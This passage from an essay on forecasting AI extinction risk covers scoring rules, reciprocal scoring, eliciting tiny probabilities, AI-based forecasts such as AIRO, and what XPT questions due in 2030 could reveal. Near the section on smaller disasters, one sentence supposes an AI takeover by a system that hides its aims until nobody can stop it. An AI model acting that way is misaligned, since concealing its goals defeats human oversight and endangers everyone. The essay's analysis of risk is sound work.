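The numbers are so large because F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. Let ε be G's lower limit, here 0.01. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to order ε² and ε³, or roughly 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. Each score varies by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a random error of about √(0.1/N). For this error to be smaller than F's advantage, N must be of order 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score.

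These rough figures leave out constants. Including them raises the first to about two billion and the second to about two trillion, so the two authors have not exaggerated. They conclude that a habit like G's is "simply empirically undetectable".

That conclusion depends on the design of the test. F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under either scoring rule. Most of those questions still wouldn't help, so an organiser who used only questions to which both forecasters give 1% or less would need about 1,000.

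Counting how many events happen is even simpler than scoring the forecasts. Suppose two forecasters gave probabilities of 3% and 0.4%, roughly the XPT groups' medians for extinction from AI by 2100, to each of 1,000 separate, comparable events. The first would expect 30 to happen and the second would expect 4. An observer who sided with the first if at least 13 happened, and with the second otherwise, would pick the wrong rate less than one time in a thousand. Even 200 events would usually be enough, since the expected numbers would be 6 and about 1.

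Estimates of this size are hard to check because there are too few comparable questions. Humanity can die out only once, so in a set of a thousand questions, the other 999 would have to be about something else. If a forecaster gave 3% to each of a thousand unlikely coups, epidemics and dam failures and only four of them happened, we would have good reason to distrust the same person's 3% for AI. This would not be proof, because the forecaster could be wrong about those events and still be right about AI. Questions about AI itself would be more relevant, but a thousand of them might all depend on how fast AI improves and so come out the same way, as the four results in the XPT did.

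The thought experiment is more persuasive for the smallest estimates. Distinguishing a probability of one in a million from one in ten million would take several million questions, even if all of them were comparable. Some superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI that low, and no realistic track record could show whether they were right.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

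Tetlock and his colleagues have proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams and reward each team for predicting another team's median forecast. A team can learn within days how well it predicted the other team's 25-year forecast. The XPT used a version of this method for its long-range questions.

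Reciprocal scoring should encourage honesty because a team that expects its rivals to work hard and report the truth has no better strategy than to do the same. But other strategies can be just as stable. If everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, each team scores best by saying 5%, whatever it believes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognise this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* and say that the rules must make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They call reciprocal scoring a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard, and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict things that can be checked.

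In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found reciprocal scoring as accurate as ordinary scoring on questions with verifiable answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked as well as traditional methods in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. The pandemic example is weaker evidence of accuracy than the comparison on verifiable questions, because nobody can check how many lives a school closure saved without seeing the same country at the same time with its schools open. Two teams can agree closely on the number even if both are wrong.

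They object that the method relies on two assumptions that may fail for AI extinction. Forecasters must be able to get closer to the truth by working harder, and they must have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Extra work won't help if there is little evidence to find. The XPT medians also now give everyone an obvious number to copy.

A third weakness is that reciprocal scoring rewards people for sharing the reference group's mistakes, even if both assumptions hold. Suppose the XPT's organisers had used it for the Mathematical Olympiad question, with the superforecasters as the target. Someone who matched the superforecasters' estimate of 2.3% would have earned the full reward, and someone who said 50% would have earned much less. By the time AI reached the gold-medal standard, the organisers would already have paid these rewards.

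Defenders of pooling can therefore use reciprocal scoring to get more careful, and perhaps less noisy, estimates from a panel, but they can't use it to find out whether the panel's shared bias is large. As a partial remedy, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest asking forecasters to predict both an event and each other's forecasts of it. If forecasters who predict each other well also predict events well at two, five and eight years, there is more reason to rely on the method at longer ranges.

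### Very small probabilities

Most people rarely have to distinguish between 0.1% and 0.001%, and they are bad at it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a plan for research after the tournament, describes how people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but overestimate it when asked to think about the event. A survey on extinction has to ask people to think about it, so their answers are prone to overestimation.

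This suggests that the estimates are too high, but it doesn't show by how much. The finding is also about people in general, and those who study small risks professionally may be less prone to this error. The planners noted that they still had to identify and validate better methods for eliciting low probabilities. The "1 in X" format, which sharply lowered the public's median, is one candidate, but nobody has shown that it gives more accurate answers about extinction.

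Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend training people in simulated worlds, where they could practise judging probabilities below 1% and learn to distinguish stable systems, which correct small disturbances, from unstable ones, which can run out of control. A simulation solves the problem of missing questions because the organisers can run it as often as they like. If a simulated society collapses once in a thousand runs, 100,000 runs will produce about 100 collapses, and anyone who guessed 5% will learn that their guess was far too high. The training could correct a habit like G's, but it would not teach anyone how often real societies collapse, since the programmers chose the rules.

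Forecasters who are unsure of a small probability also have to decide which number to report. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The mean is about 3.4% and the median is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the usual scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean, though the median may be closer to what most of us mean by a "true belief". They see this as one reason estimates may be inflated.

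Reporting the mean is reasonable if the estimate is for deciding whether to buy a safeguard, because the expected loss depends on the mean. But two experts with identical views could report 3.4% and 0.1% if only one of them reports the mean, and anyone pooling their answers would mistake this for a disagreement about AI. Asking each expert for the whole distribution would show that they agree.

### Forecasts of the distant future

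Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Seeing five times as far is a large advantage, but the XPT's forecasts of extinction by 2100 looked 78 years ahead, about 95 times as far as 300 days.

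Research on longer forecasts is scarce because few scientists want to wait decades for a result. Astral Codex Ten finds only one study encouraging, a study of 25-year forecasts, and doubts that its result would generalise. Tetlock and his co-authors also promise little foresight. They expect the most useful participants in tournaments on existential risk to be people who revise their short-range forecasts quickly, and argue that information about only the next one to five years could still save many lives.

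That is a reasonable defence of tournaments, but it does little to support a probability for 2100. A government that relied on this defence would watch for warning signs and adjust its policies every year or two. It would need the panel's long-range estimate mainly to decide how much to spend on monitoring.

AI may eventually make it possible to test long-range forecasts. Developers can already give a forecasting system a snapshot of old data and ask it about events that have since happened. Astral Codex Ten's ideal experiment would remove everything after a chosen date from an AI's knowledge and have it forecast the decades that followed. Researchers could then score a 25-year forecast without waiting 25 years and repeat the test from many starting dates, but every test would cover a period in which humanity survived.

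### Smaller disasters that people can count

Another approach is to forecast serious harms that would leave people alive to check the forecasts. *Probability of AI Caused Disaster* describes two such questions on Metaculus. Forecasters gave an 80% chance to an AI disaster causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and 25% to one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, which implies a 55% chance of reaching the first threshold but not the second. Most questions in a similar series on the prediction site Manifold had fewer than 15 traders, so few people had an incentive to correct a bad price.

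The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI systems to do this on a larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four leading models, which at the launch in September were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its reasons. The project repeats the forecasts every week.

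| AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP's experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford's figure for 2050, below 5%, dates from two weeks later and may reflect an update. AIRO also forecasts total harm from AI-related incidents, epidemics caused by people, and cyberattacks. A harm can reach each level through deaths, illness or economic damage, so $220 billion of damage in which nobody dies reaches the same level as 100,000 deaths.

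One reason to take the models seriously is that in July 2026 the best AI forecasters matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that matching here means being statistically indistinguishable, and compares the AI systems' recent success in public tournaments to exhibition matches. None of the ForecastBench questions were about anything like a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The human superforecasters also had strong records, but they gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%.

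The four models may add fewer than four independent judgements. Their estimates for 2050 run from 1.5% to 7.5% with a median of 6%, so three of the four lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Two companies made all four models. If the models' errors are as strongly correlated as those Fortuna and Bertalanič found for different models on numerical questions, the four are equivalent to about 1.4 independent opinions. Their searches can also return the LEAP experts' published estimates, though the models' median for 2050 is three times the experts'.

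AIRO's conditional forecasts deserve extra caution. The institute asks the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster over the next six months than they forecast. When each model assumed an outcome at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the institute has not yet finished testing by how much.

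An AI model can answer a thousand questions about unlikely events every week, which no panel of experts would do. Researchers could therefore run the 1,000-question test on AIRO's models and check whether events the models give a 0.5% chance happen about one time in 200. If a model passed, there would be better evidence of its calibration on rare events than there is now for any human expert.

Nobody knows how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow, so estimating the odds of a global catastrophe from smaller disasters is hard for the same reason as in titotal's terrorism example. A catastrophe that killed ten per cent of humanity would cause about 800 million deaths, 800,000 times as many as a disaster that kills a thousand people. If each tenfold rise in deaths makes a disaster three times rarer, the catastrophe is about 650 times rarer than the smaller disaster, but if each rise makes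 it ten times rarer, the catastrophe is 800,000 times rarer. A few observed disasters would not be enough to show which rate is right. An AI takeover might not follow any such pattern, since a system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it might cause few small disasters first.

### What the results due by 2030 could change

The next group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI with human-level general abilities exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A reader who now trusts the two groups equally should raise the experts' share of that trust from 50% to 90% if he has, but lower it only to 48% if he has not. As with the benchmarks, this trust would apply to forecasts of AI progress.

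Other questions cover US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The answers would show whether AI was transforming the economy as well as passing tests. An economic transformation would make the sceptics' expectation that the world changes slowly look weaker. If AI passed every test but the economy hardly changed, that expectation would look stronger, and so would the case for giving the superforecasters more weight.

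The MIT panel's forecasts also end in 2030. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be a 15% chance that none caused a catastrophe by 2030. A sceptic who gave each risk 1% would put that chance at 83%, so a period without catastrophe would favour the sceptic by more than five to one. But the risks surely rise and fall together, which weakens the evidence. If governments had acted in the meantime, the panel could also fairly reply that its figures assumed they would carry on as before.

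Some questions would do little to show which group forecasts better, whatever the outcome, because the groups gave similar answers. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the smaller AI disaster by 2050 in LEAP's ninth wave, superforecasters gave it a 70% chance and experts 62%. If it happens, the result will favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.13 to 1.

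Organisers can do better by choosing questions for what the answers would reveal. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about AI risk this way. In a conditional tree, experts say how the answer to one question would change their probability for the next, and so on up to the event they care about. Organisers can then see before the deadline whether a question is worth asking. The method relies on experts' predictions of how they would change their probabilities, so it helps most if they later change them that way.

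The 2030 results will also extend the XPT's record from about three years to eight. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction. If they do, the case for weighting the panel by its members' scores will be stronger than it was after the first 38 questions. Weighting them this way would still assume that people who are good at forecasting spending and benchmarks over eight years are also good at forecasting, over 78 years, whether an AI that could kill everyone would do so.

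If humanity survives to 2030, that will be almost no evidence about which XPT group to trust on extinction from AI. Both groups' median probabilities of such an extinction by 2030 were so low that a reader who trusted the groups equally in 2022 should then reduce the AI experts' share of that trust only from 50% to 49.995%.
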